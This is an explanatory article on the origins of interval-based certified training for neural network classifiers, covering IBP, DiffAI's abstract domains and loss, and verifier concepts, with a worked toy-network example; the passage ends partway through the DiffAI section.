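# Origins of interval-based certified training: DiffAI, IBP and CROWN-IBP

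## Why train a network so that its robustness can be proved?

Certified training trains neural networks so that a computer program can later prove, input by input, that no small change to the input alters the network's answer. The field grew out of image classification, where networks with excellent test scores failed on images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference. Between 2018 and 2020, three related methods brought interval arithmetic, a fast way of calculating with ranges of numbers, into this kind of training. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev published the first, DiffAI, in 2018. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues then simplified the idea to interval bound propagation (IBP) and trained it more carefully in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*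 (2019), Zhang, Chen and colleagues combined interval bounds with tighter bounds that take more computation, and named the result CROWN-IBP.

### Perturbations and the worst-case loss

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and computes a number called a logit for each class. It predicts the class with the largest logit. The true class's margin over another class is its logit minus the other class's logit, so a prediction is correct when every margin is positive.

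An adversarial perturbation is a small change to x that pushes some margin below zero. Most of this literature makes "small" precise by letting each input value move by at most ε, the perturbation radius, independently of the others. The inputs within reach form the ℓ∞ ball around x:

B(x, ε) = {x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i}

With pixel values between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 lets every pixel change by up to a tenth of the range from black to white. For colour images, researchers usually write the radius as a fraction such as 8/255, because each colour value has 256 levels. The ball only approximates the set of changes nobody would notice. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) point out that it leaves out rotations and the manufactured glasses that had fooled face recognition software. Large radii also make no sense,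 because an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) remark in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

As an example, a toy network has two inputs, (x1, x2) = (0.6, 0.4), and two hidden units, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The true class has logit h1 + h2 + 0.1, class 1 has h1 − h2, and class 2 has 2·h2 + 0.15. At the given input the logits are 1.3, 0.8 and 0.55, so the true class has a margin of 0.5 over class 1 and 0.75 over class 2. With ε = 0.2, x1 can range from 0.4 to 0.8 and x2 from 0.2 to 0.6.

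Ordinary training minimises a loss at the data points themselves, usually the cross-entropy. Cross-entropy depends on the logits only through the margins mⱼ:

L = log(1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ))

For the toy network this gives 0.73. Robust training aims at the largest loss anywhere in the ball instead. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over the network's weights θ of an average of maxima:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

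The inner maximum is the worst-case loss. If it is below log 2, about 0.69, no perturbation in the ball can cause an error, because a single non-positive margin makes the loss at least log 2. The worst-case loss is hard to compute because a deep network's loss has many local maxima as the input varies, and finding one does not prove that it is the highest.

### What an attack leaves open

Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point in the ball, moves every input value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the point back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. They then trained the network on the perturbed input instead of the original. This worked far better than earlier defences. With ordinary training, the accuracy of their MNIST digit classifier fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under a one-step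 attack at ε = 0.3. With PGD training, it kept 89.3% accuracy against the strongest attack they tried.

But PGD only evaluates individual points in the ball, so the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Even the toy network's loss has two peaks. Small gradient steps from (0.7, 0.25) lead to (0.4, 0.2) and stop at a loss of 0.84, with no sign that a higher peak exists. Steps from (0.6, 0.4) lead to that peak at (0.4, 0.4), where the loss is 0.87, the true maximum.

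Mądry and colleagues investigated this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledged that such runs could miss isolated maxima with much higher loss. The measured robustness did depend on how much computation the attack used. Their MNIST network kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from one start, and the 89.3% given above against 100 steps with 20 restarts.

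Gowal and colleagues use an example to show that a network can withstand a PGD attack on an image without being robust there. They tested an "eight" from the MNIST test set on a medium-sized network trained with IBP for ε = 0.1. PGD, with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, found no perturbation of that size that changed the answer, but an exhaustive search found one that made the network classify the image as a "two". Their plots of the loss suggest that PGD missed this perturbation because it lies in a corner of the ball, where steps of fixed length bounce between the sides without landing on it, and because the gradient points elsewhere over much of the ball. This is a single image chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often PGD fails.

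*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes a further problem with training on a lower bound. The estimated loss is too low for networks on which the attack is weak, so minimising it tends to favour those networks. With an upper bound, the optimiser instead moves away from networks where the bound is loose, because their loss looks too high. An upper bound is also available in principle, because cross-entropy rises whenever a margin falls. Substituting a guaranteed lower bound on each margin over the ball into the formula for L therefore gives a value that the worst-case loss cannot exceed.

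### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a radius, and tries to prove that all margins stay positive over the ball. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) distinguish two kinds. A complete verifier works with the exact set of outputs that inputs in the ball can produce and, given enough time, returns either a proof or a perturbation that causes an error. An incomplete verifier works with a larger, simpler set that contains the exact one. If the larger set contains no errors, neither does the exact set. If it does contain an error, the result is inconclusive, because there may be no input in the ball that produces that output.

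Complete verifiers get their exactness by splitting into cases. In the toy network x1 + x2 stays between 0.6 and 1.4, so h1 is always switched on. The input of h2 runs from −0.2 to 0.6, which makes h2 an unstable ReLU, and a verifier has to consider two cases:

- With h2 on, the margins are 2(x1 − x2) + 0.1, which is at least 0.1, and 2·x2 − 0.05, which is at least 0.35.
- With h2 off, the margins are exactly 0.1 and x1 + x2 − 0.05, which is at least 0.75.

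All of these are positive, so the input is verified. The smallest margins over both cases, 0.1 and 0.35, give an upper bound of 0.96 on the loss. The true maximum is lower, at 0.87, because no single perturbation produces both margins.

Two cases are easy, but k unstable units can mean 2ᵏ of them, and the general problem is NP-complete. Some complete verifiers hand it to SMT solvers (satisfiability modulo theories), logic programs that can also reason about arithmetic. Others use mixed-integer programming, which optimises over continuous and whole-number variables together. For a ReLU with input z between l < 0 and u > 0 and output h, Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

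h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·a,  h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. If a can take any value from 0 to 1, the case split disappears and the problem becomes a linear program, which is much easier to solve. The result is less precise, because the relaxed constraints allow outputs the network can't produce. When the input of h2 is 0.2, the real output is 0.2, but the relaxed constraints allow anything from 0.2 to 0.3. Many incomplete verifiers use this relaxation, and others use looser or tighter ones.

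Neither sort of verifier copes well with networks whose training ignored verification. Often the network is not robust, so there is nothing to prove. But verifiers also struggle with networks that resist attack. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, ran a complete verifier on a PGD-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.1. With an hour per image, it proved only 19 of the first 100 robust. When they also pushed the weights towards zero during training and pruned the small ones, the figure rose to 89% on the full test set, with two minutes per image. Gowal and colleagues trained a network with PGD and found that PGD attacks caused errors on 1.34% of test images at the same radius, but they could not prove any bound on the error rate under attack better than the trivial 100%.

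Relaxations fail on such networks because their slack accumulates. A loose range at one unit widens the ranges of all units that depend on it, and nothing in ordinary or PGD training discourages weights that make this worse. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) report in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* that earlier certificates for PGD-trained MNIST networks had reached only small radii such as 0.05. Their tighter relaxation gave useful certificates at 0.1, as did the solver of Tjeng and colleagues at about the same time. So by late 2018 it was possible to verify a network after training, at least for moderate networks on an easy dataset and with a lot of computation.

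Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) argue in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* that even a fast verifier would be of limited use, because a failed proof doesn't show how to change the network. This is a reason to make the verifier part of training. Its bound must then be fast enough to recompute at every step, and differentiable so that gradients can reach the weights. These requirements rule out complete verifiers, so the remaining choice is which incomplete verifier to use.

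### Three error rates and one guarantee

Papers in this area report three numbers for a trained network. The standard error is the share of unperturbed test inputs that it misclassifies. The PGD error is the share that it misclassifies under a PGD attack, and it is a lower bound on the true worst-case error. The verified error is the share that a verifier fails to prove correct over the whole ball, and it is an upper bound. Wong and Kolter give all three for two MNIST networks at ε = 0.1:

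| Training | Standard error | PGD error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| On a provable bound | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |

For the second network, the true worst-case error is between 4.11% and 5.82%. The verified error depends on the verifier as well as the network, so a better verifier may lower it without any change to the weights. With a complete verifier and unlimited time, the verified error would equal the true worst-case error. Tjeng and colleagues achieved this for one MNIST classifier at this radius, finding adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proving the rest robust. Usually there is a time limit. Gowal and colleagues allowed ten minutes per image, then fell back on a linear relaxation and counted any image still unresolved as an error.

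Verifying a test input proves that the network assigns the true label to every point in a ball of a given radius around it, whatever attack anyone invents later. The guarantee does not cover larger changes, rotations or other images. The verified error on a test set also does not certify a new image, whose true label is unknown. Wong and Kolter show that a verifier can still check whether the prediction is the same throughout the ball around the new image. If it is, the image cannot be a misclassified perturbation, within that radius, of an image the network classifies correctly, because the original would lie in the same ball and get the same prediction. The check catches every adversarial example of this kind, though it also rejects some harmless images.

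The main benchmarks are three collections of small images. MNIST has 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 is much harder and has 10,000 test images, which are colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. SVHN has about 26,000 test images of house numbers cropped from street photographs.

### Other ways to train for a proof in 2018

When interval methods were introduced, they had several competitors, most of which aimed for tighter bounds. Wong and Kolter started from the linear relaxation above. Every linear program has a dual, a companion problem in which any feasible solution bounds the original optimum. Wong and Kolter showed that a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network produces one such solution. The slow step is computing the range of each hidden unit, which requires sending a separate vector through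 the network for every input dimension, and more for the unstable units. Their MNIST classifier took about five hours to train on one graphics card, between a hundred and a thousand times as long as ordinary training.

In *Certified Defenses*, Raghunathan and colleagues bounded how steeply a margin can change anywhere in the ball. For a network with one hidden layer, this leads to a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknown is a matrix. The program involves only the weights, so one solution covers all inputs. Its dual reduces to a largest-eigenvalue computation, which they added to the training loss as a penalty. The method did not extend to deeper networks.

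Dvijotham and colleagues also used a dual bound, one that is valid for any values of the dual variables. They could therefore train a second network, the verifier, to output good values for each example instead of solving an optimisation problem every time. If the verifier is poorly trained, the bound is loose but still valid.

Xiao and colleagues instead trained networks that a complete verifier could check faster. They added a penalty of −tanh(1 + u·l) for each ReLU to the PGD training loss, where l and u bound the ReLU's input. The product u·l is negative exactly when the unit is unstable, so lowering the penalty reduces the number of units on which the verifier must branch. This made verification 4 to 13 times faster. However, the training loss does not bound the error, so the verified error is unknown until the solver has run.

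Two of these methods already used interval arithmetic to compute ranges for the hidden units quickly. Dvijotham and colleagues did this before computing the dual bound, and Xiao and colleagues did it before running the solver.

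## How does a box of inputs pass through a network?

Interval arithmetic takes a range for each input of a calculation and returns a range that is certain to contain the result. The ball B(x, ε) is already a box, with a separate range for each input, so interval arithmetic can use it directly. From this box, IBP computes a box that contains the possible values of the first hidden layer, then uses that to compute one for the second layer, and so on until every logit has a lower and an upper bound.

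### The rules for one layer

Most networks alternate affine layers with activation functions. An affine layer, which may be a convolution, multiplies its input z by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b. An activation function, such as ReLU, then acts on each coordinate separately.

For the affine step it helps to describe a box by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width in each coordinate. If the incoming box has lower ends l and upper ends u, the rules that Gowal and colleagues use are:

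μ = (u + l)/2,  r = (u − l)/2

μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W|r

l′ = μ′ − r′,  u′ = μ′ + r′

Here |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. Any point in the incoming box can be written as μ + d, where each dⱼ lies between −rⱼ and rⱼ. Output i is then (Wμ + b)ᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼdⱼ. Each term of the sum has absolute value at most |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ, so the output stays within a radius of (|W|r)ᵢ around its centre, (Wμ + b)ᵢ. It reaches the upper limit when every dⱼ has size rⱼ and the same sign as Wᵢⱼ, and the lower limit when every dⱼ has size rⱼ and the opposite sign. The rule therefore gives the smallest interval that contains all of a single unit's outputs over the incoming box.

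ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its smallest output comes from the lower end and its largest from the upper end:

l′ = ReLU(l),  u′ = ReLU(u)

The same rule works for the sigmoid, tanh and any other increasing function.

These rules are sound, which means they never lead to a false proof. The first box contains every perturbed input. If a layer's input lies in the incoming box, its output lies in the outgoing one, so the last box contains the logits of every perturbed input. To bound a margin from below, IBP subtracts the other class's upper bound from the true class's lower bound. If the result is positive for every other class, the input is verified. Like any incomplete verifier, IBP may fail to verify a robust input, because the last box can also contain logits that no perturbed input produces.

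### The example network

In the example network the first box has centre (0.6, 0.4) and radius 0.2 in both coordinates. The first layer computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. Their centres are 1.0 and 0.2, and both have radius 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, because the minus sign disappears in |W|. ReLU leaves [0.6, 1.4] unchanged and cuts [−0.2, 0.6] down to [0, 0.6], which gives h2 a new centre of 0.3 and a radius of 0.3. The true class's logit, h1 + h2 + 0.1, then has centre 1.4 and radius 0.7. The other two follow in the same way:

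| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | [0.6, 1.4] | [0.6, 1.4] |
| x1 − x2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | [−0.2, 0.6] | [−0.2, 0.6] |
| h1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | [0.6, 1.4] | [0.6, 1.4] |
| h2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | [0, 0.6] | [0, 0.6] |
| True class's logit | 1.4 | 0.7 | [0.7, 2.1] | [0.9, 1.7] |
| Class 1 logit | 0.7 | 0.7 | [0, 1.4] | [0.4, 1.2] |
| Class 2 logit | 0.75 | 0.6 | [0.15, 1.35] | [0.15, 1.35] |

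The centres in the last three rows differ from the logits at the unperturbed input (1.3, 0.8 and 0.55) because ReLU cut off only one end of h2's interval, which moved its centre. Computing those logits requires an ordinary forward pass as well.

The lower bound on the margin over class 1 is 0.7 − 1.4 = −0.70, and over class 2 it is 0.7 − 1.35 = −0.65. The true minimum margins are 0.10 and 0.35, so the network is robust at this input, but the box bounds are too loose to prove it. Both bounds are positive, and so prove robustness, when the radius ε is below 0.0625. The network is robust for every ε below 0.375, a limit six times as large.

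### Why the box is loose

The logits share the hidden units h1 and h2, but a box only records a range for each number, not which values occur together. The bound of −0.70 combines a true-class logit of 0.7, which requires h1 = 0.6, with a class 1 logit of 1.4, which requires h1 = 1.4, so no input produces both. The bound for class 2 likewise uses h2 = 0 in one logit and h2 = 0.6 in the other. The hidden layer has the same problem. Its box contains the point (0.6, 0), which gives the lower bound of 0.7, but no input reaches that point, because h1 is 0.6 only at the input (0.4, 0.2), where h2 is 0.2. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) has a simpler example, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always 0, but if x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1].

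Part of the looseness in the example comes from the final subtraction. Even with the true range of each logit, the margins would come out as 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.30 and 0.9 − 1.35 = −0.45. Gowal and colleagues reduce this looseness by merging the last layer with the subtraction before computing the bounds.

The rest of the looseness builds up between layers. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measures it with tightness, which is the radius of the smallest box containing the true outputs divided by the radius of the box from the layer-by-layer rules. A tightness of 1 means the two boxes are the same size, and a tightness near 0 means the bounds are too loose to be useful. In the example, tightness is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, for the true class and class 1, while class 2 has a tightness of 1.

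The tightness of the bounds depends largely on the signs of the weights. In the example, x2 raises h1 and lowers h2. When both units are on, the two effects cancel in h1 + h2, which equals 2·x1, but the interval rules treat x2 as if it could be high for one unit and low for the other. If all weights are non-negative, no such cancellation can occur, since every unit reaches its minimum at the same corner of the input box. The logit box is then exact, although the margins may still be too low, because a margin subtracts one logit from another.

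Requiring the box to be exact severely restricts the network's weights. *Understanding Certified Training* considers two weight matrices whose product is a d × d matrix. For the box to be exact, only 2d − 1 of the product's d² signs can be chosen freely, which is 199 out of 10,000 when d = 100.

Some looseness is also unavoidable, whatever the weights. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves this for ReLU networks that give the same output for different inputs. Suppose a network with one input outputs 0 at −1 and at 1, and something positive everywhere in between. Then there is an interval strictly inside [−1, 1] for which the interval bounds include 0, even though the network never outputs 0 there. Rewriting the same function with other weights may make this interval wider or narrower, but can't remove the problem.

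### Cost and gradients

Boxes are fast to propagate. An ordinary forward pass needs one matrix multiplication per affine layer, and IBP needs two, Wμ and |W|r. IBP therefore takes about as much computation as two forward passes, however many inputs the network has. Working directly with lower and upper bounds would take four multiplications, because positive and negative weights pair with different bounds. Gowal and colleagues therefore switch to centres and radii for affine layers and back again for activations, which adds little computation.

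They timed one epoch, a full pass through the training images, for their smallest MNIST network on one graphics card:

| Training | Time per epoch |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 seconds |
| IBP | 3.5 seconds |
| PGD, with seven steps | 8.5 seconds |
| Linear relaxation (a faster version of Wong and Kolter's method) | 2 minutes |

Training on a guaranteed bound took less than half as long as training against an attack, which provides no guarantee, and was more than thirty times as fast as training on the tighter bound.

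In the example, computing the cross-entropy from the interval bounds on the margins gives a training loss of log(1 + e^0.70 + e^0.65), or about 1.60, far above the true worst-case loss of 0.87.

Gradient descent also requires the derivative of this number with respect to each weight. Each step of the calculation has a simple derivative. The centre Wμ + b is linear in the weights, and in the radius, |w| has slope 1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one. ReLU has slope 1 or 0 at each end of the interval. The derivative is undefined only where a weight or a ReLU input is exactly zero, and software uses a fixed value there, as it does in ordinary training. Automatic differentiation can therefore handle the whole calculation as it would for any other network.

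For example, the weight that multiplies x2 in h2 is −1. Because it is negative, the upper end of h2 uses the lowest value of x2, 0.2, and equals 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Changing the weight to −1.1 lowers this end to 0.58. The upper bound on the class 2 logit then falls from 1.35 to 1.31, and the loss bound falls from 1.595 to 1.580. The lower end of h2 stays at 0, where ReLU has slope 0, so it contributes nothing to the gradient.

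The margin of −0.70 is the difference of 0.70 between the centres of two logits, minus radii that add up to 1.40. Training can improve this bound by moving the centres apart, as ordinary training does, or by shrinking the radii with weights that suit interval arithmetic.

### Interval methods before 2018

This arithmetic comes from interval analysis, a field that *60th Anniversary of the Seminal Paper on Interval Analysis and Computations* (Anguelov and Markov, 2018) traces to a Japanese master's thesis of 1956. Teruo Sunaga summarised the thesis in *Theory of an interval algebra and its application to numerical analysis* (1958). To guarantee the results of computer calculations, Sunaga combined interval operations with directed rounding, which rounds lower ends down and upper ends up so that rounding errors can't push the true value outside the interval. Ramon Moore developed the methods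 further in a 1962 dissertation at Stanford and popularised them in the book *Interval Analysis* (1966).

As early as 1991, Omae, Fujioka and colleagues trained neural networks on intervals in *Learning Algorithms of Neural Networks for Interval-Valued Data*. They were interested in measurements that fluctuate or are imprecise, not in attacks. They passed boxes through a network with one hidden layer by the same rules as above, and trained it on the largest squared error anywhere in the output interval. This error occurs at the lower end of the interval when the target is 1 and at the upper end when it is 0. They worked out the gradients by hand, with eight cases for the hidden weights, depending on the target and the signs of the weights.

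On six boxes in the plane, their network classified every box correctly. Another network, which they trained by ordinary backpropagation on the corners of the boxes, got all the corners right but misclassified part of the area inside. Adding midpoints would help, but with n inputs each box would then need 3ⁿ training points. In another test, boxes from the two classes overlapped, so no network could get everything right. Training on the worst-case error alone gave a poorer boundary in this test than training on an equal mix of the worst-case and best-case errors. All of these examples had two inputs, so they are little evidence of how the method would perform on images with hundreds or thousands.

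By 2017 some verifiers were also using intervals. Gowal and colleagues cite two SMT-based ones, Reluplex and a solver by Rüdiger Ehlers, as sources for their own method. A more direct predecessor is AI2 (abstract interpretation for artificial intelligence), the analyser that Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) presented. Abstract interpretation, a theory from program analysis, follows simplified sets of values through a program, so that one run of the analysis covers all runs of the program. When the sets are boxes, this amounts to interval arithmetic. AI2 could also use other shapes, including zonotopes, which record how coordinates vary together.

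Gehr and colleagues tested how much the choice of shape matters on networks trained without regard to verification. They took ten images from each dataset and allowed every pixel within δ of full brightness to become brighter, independently of the others. Using six values of δ, from 0.001 to 0.085, gave them 60 properties to prove per network. On their largest fully connected MNIST network, with nine layers of 200 units, they proved 11 of the 60 with boxes and 43 with zonotopes. With boxes, they proved none for δ above 0.005. On the CIFAR-10 network of the same size, they proved 25 with boxes and 35 with zonotopes. Ten images is a small sample, but the MNIST result is unlikely to be due to chance, and it gave people good reason to think boxes were too imprecise for deep networks.

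They also used AI2, with zonotopes, to compare defences. For each of 20 random MNIST images, they looked for the longest step in the direction of a one-step gradient attack along which AI2 could still prove the prediction correct. The average was 0.026 for an ordinary convolutional network and 0.209 for the same network after PGD training. Proving robustness along one line through the ball is much weaker than proving it over the whole ball, but the result shows that training can change how much an analyser can prove. AI2 only analysed networks after training. *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (2018), by Mirman, Gehr and Vechev from the same group, made this kind of analysis part of the training.

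## How did DiffAI turn program analysis into a training loss?

DiffAI runs an analysis like AI2's at every training step and changes the weights so that the analysis succeeds on more inputs. Mirman and colleagues explain why this is necessary in the slides of their 2018 conference talk by comparing networks with ordinary software. A program can be correct even though no analyser can prove it, and analysers often can't prove that a network resists attack even when it does. Programmers who need a proof write their code so that the analyser can verify it. Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2020) call this "programming to prove" in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*. DiffAI similarly uses gradient descent to find weights that let the analyser verify the network.

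Mirman and colleagues designed several analyses that are differentiable and fast enough to use in training. The simplest uses boxes and is the same calculation as IBP. The others use zonotopes, which give tighter bounds but require more computation.

### From a set of inputs to a bound on the loss

Abstract interpretation replaces a set of points, which may be infinite, with a short description that a computer can store. An abstract domain is a family of such descriptions. Abstraction turns a set into a description that covers it, and concretisation turns a description d back into the set of points it stands for, written γ(d). In the box domain, a description consists of a centre c and a radius b for each coordinate, and

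γ(c, b) = {c + b ⊙ β : every βᵢ is between −1 and 1}

where ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The ball B(x, ε) is itself a box, so abstracting it loses nothing. A round or tilted set would need a box larger than itself, and the box would then include points that don't belong to the set.

Each operation f in the network needs an abstract transformer f#, a rule that takes a description and returns a new one. The transformer is sound if

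f(γ(d)) ⊆ γ(f#(d)) for every description d

The function f maps every point in the first set to a point in the second. The interval rules for affine layers and ReLU meet this condition.

Sound transformers remain sound when they follow one another. Suppose a network applies f and then g. Then

g(f(γ(d))) ⊆ g(γ(f#(d))) ⊆ γ(g#(f#(d)))

The first inclusion holds because f# is sound, and the second holds because g# is sound. The same argument extends to any number of layers, so analysing a new type of layer requires only one new rule and a proof that the rule is sound.

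DiffAI treats the loss as one more operation at the end of the network. Let ball(x) be the description of B(x, ε), and let m(d) be an upper bound on the numbers in γ(d). The abstract loss for an input x with true class y is then

AbsLoss(x) = m(Loss#(Net#(ball(x))))

The central theorem is that Loss(Net(x′)) ≤ AbsLoss(x) for every x′ in the ball. Each such x′ lies in γ(ball(x)). Because Net# and Loss# are sound, the set that Net# returns contains the logits Net(x′), and the set that Loss# returns contains their loss. AbsLoss(x) is at least as large as every value in that second set, so it bounds the worst-case loss over the ball from above.

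The proof holds for any weights, so the bound is valid at every training step. A crude domain makes the bound looser but doesn't invalidate it.

Mirman and colleagues wrote their abstract transformers in PyTorch, a library that differentiates calculations automatically, so nobody has to derive gradients by hand for a new domain or a deeper network. Patrick and Radhia Cousot had formalised abstract interpretation in the 1970s, and engineers already used it to check large industrial programs. As far as Mirman and colleagues knew, nobody had combined abstract interpretation with automatic differentiation before.

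### Zonotopes and hybrid zonotopes

A zonotope keeps some of the information that a box loses about which values occur together. It writes every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared error terms, each between −1 and 1. In the example network, e1 stands for the perturbation of x1 and e2 for that of x2:

x1 = 0.6 + 0.2·e1

x2 = 0.4 + 0.2·e2

x1 + x2 = 1.0 + 0.2·e1 + 0.2·e2

x1 − x2 = 0.2 + 0.2·e1 − 0.2·e2

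The sum and the difference share e1 and e2, so the zonotope excludes combinations that the box allows, such as a sum of 0.6 with a difference of 0.

A zonotope has a centre c and a matrix R with one row per unit and one column per error term. An affine layer turns c into Wc + b and R into WR. This step takes no absolute values, so opposite effects can cancel and the result is exact. All the imprecision comes from unstable ReLUs. To find the range of one unit, the analysis adds up the absolute values in its row of R and uses the total as the radius.

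The drawback is the size of R, which starts with one column for each input value and gains another for every unstable ReLU. ConvSuper is the largest network for which Mirman and colleagues reported verified errors. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, its first two convolutional layers have 28,800 and 23,328 units. If every unit in the first layer is unstable, R at the second layer has 31,872 columns and 23,328 rows, or about 744 million entries. Storing them in single precision takes about 3 gigabytes for one image.

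Mirman and colleagues therefore also used hybrid zonotopes, which add a box to a zonotope with a fixed number of error terms. The value of a unit v is

c_v + b_v·β_v + Σⱼ R_vj·eⱼ

All units share the terms eⱼ, one for each input value, but each unit v has its own β_v. When a ReLU introduces a new error, the analysis adds it to the radius b_v instead of giving R another column. In the second layer of ConvSuper, R then has about 72 million entries, a tenth as many as before. An affine layer applies W to the centre and the shared terms, and |W| to the radius b. A hybrid zonotope is a box if it has no shared terms and an ordinary zonotope if b = 0.

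The idea comes from the analysis of numerical software. *Perturbed affine arithmetic for invariant computation in numerical program analysis* (Goubault and Putot, 2008) studies programs such as digital filters, which update their variables in a loop. A variable may follow a different formula after each pass through the loop, and the analysis needs one formula that covers them all. Goubault and Putot added an error term for the difference, with no known relation to the errors of other variables. Such a term can't cancel, so if a variable's added error is β, subtracting the variable from itself leaves an error of 2β, as it would with intervals.

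### Rules for an unstable ReLU

A ReLU that is always on returns its input, and one that is always off returns zero, so a zonotope can represent both cases exactly. An unstable ReLU is on for some inputs and off for others, and a zonotope can only approximate its bent graph.

AI2 handled a layer's units one at a time. For each unit, it analysed the cases z ≥ 0 and z < 0 separately, then merged the results into one zonotope. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) describes this merging step as computationally demanding and imprecise. The first layer of ConvSuper alone would need up to 28,800 of these steps in sequence for every image.

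DiffAI's rules are pointwise: updating a unit's description requires only the description of that unit's own input and leaves all other units unchanged. The units therefore no longer have to be processed one after another, and a graphics card can apply the same few operations to every unit in a layer, and to every image in a batch, at the same time. This made it practical to repeat the analysis at every training step.

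Let z be the input of an unstable ReLU, with range l to u, and let e be a new error term. The two basic rules are:

zBox: h = u/2 + (u/2)·e

zDiag: h = z − l/2 − (l/2)·e

zBox keeps only the output range, from 0 to u, and discards any relation to z. zDiag relies on the fact that ReLU(z) exceeds z by at least 0 and at most −l. It keeps all the error terms of z and adds one for the uncertain excess. In return, it allows outputs from l to u − l, including negative ones that a ReLU can't produce.

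The input of h2 in the example network ranges from −0.2 to 0.6. The two rules give:

zBox: h2 = 0.3 + 0.3·e3

zDiag: h2 = 0.3 + 0.2·e1 − 0.2·e2 + 0.1·e3

The true class's margin is 2·h2 + 0.1 over class 1 and h1 − h2 − 0.05 over class 2. For class 1, the bound depends only on the lowest value of h2. In zBox that value is 0, which is correct, so the bound of 0.10 is exact. In zDiag h2 can fall to −0.2, so the bound is −0.30. For class 2, the relation between h1 and h2 matters, because raising x1 raises both units equally and leaves the margin unchanged. zDiag preserves this relation, so e1 cancels and the bound is 0.15, while zBox drops it and gives a bound of −0.05.

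The hybrid versions of these rules, hBox and hDiag, put the new error into the unit's own radius. The table gives all the bounds when the analysis first computes the logits and then subtracts them:

| Domain and rule | Margin over class 1 | Margin over class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Box | −0.70 | −0.65 |
| hBox | 0.10 | −0.65 |
| zBox | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| hDiag | −0.30 | −0.05 |
| zDiag | −0.30 | 0.15 |
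| True minimum | 0.10 | 0.35 |

With hBox, the margin over class 2 is no better than with a plain box. The new error of 0.3 in h2 contributes 0.3 to the true class's logit and 0.6 to class 2's. A full zonotope subtracts these contributions, leaving 0.3, but a hybrid zonotope must add them, giving 0.9.

No single rule proves this input robust, but zBox and zDiag together do. zBox proves that the margin over class 1 is positive, and zDiag proves the same for class 2. These results can be combined because each bound is valid independently of the others.

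Mirman and colleagues combined the rules differently in zSwitch, which chooses between zBox and zDiag at each unit by estimating which gives the smaller volume. Singh and colleagues calculate a simple measure of this kind, the area of the parallelogram that each rule covers in a plot of h against z. The area is u(u − l) for zBox and −l(u − l) for zDiag, so zBox has the smaller area if most of the input range is negative, and zDiag if most of it is positive. For h2, the areas are 0.48 for zBox and 0.16 for zDiag, so this measure favours zDiag, although zBox gives the better bound for class 1. A choice based on one unit can't take into account how later layers will use its output.

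zSmooth takes a weighted average of zBox and zDiag, with weights that also depend on a volume estimate. The average is sound because both rules can represent the true output, and so any weighted average of the two representations equals it as well. With equal weights, the example's bounds are −0.10 and 0.05. The advantage over zSwitch lies in training. A tiny change in a weight can make zSwitch change from one rule to the other, and the loss then jumps. An average whose weights change gradually avoids that jump. The hybrid versions are hSwitch and hSmooth.

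Singh and colleagues, who include all three DiffAI authors, later treated zBox and zDiag as the two ends of a range of rules, with slopes from 0 to 1. Their verifier, DeepZ, uses the slope u/(u − l), which gives the smallest area. This rule is equivalent to the linear relaxation of Wong and Kolter. For h2, the slope is 0.75 and the area is 0.12. The margin bounds are then −0.20 and 0.25, so even the rule with the smallest area fails to verify the example.

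### The loss that DiffAI minimises

The training loss has an ordinary part and an abstract part. Mirman and colleagues used

L = cross-entropy(x) + 0.1·softplus(v)

where softplus(v) = log(1 + eᵛ). The cross-entropy is the usual loss at the unperturbed input. The number v is the largest margin violation, an upper bound on how far any wrong class's logit can rise above the true class's logit within the ball. If v is negative, the input is verified.

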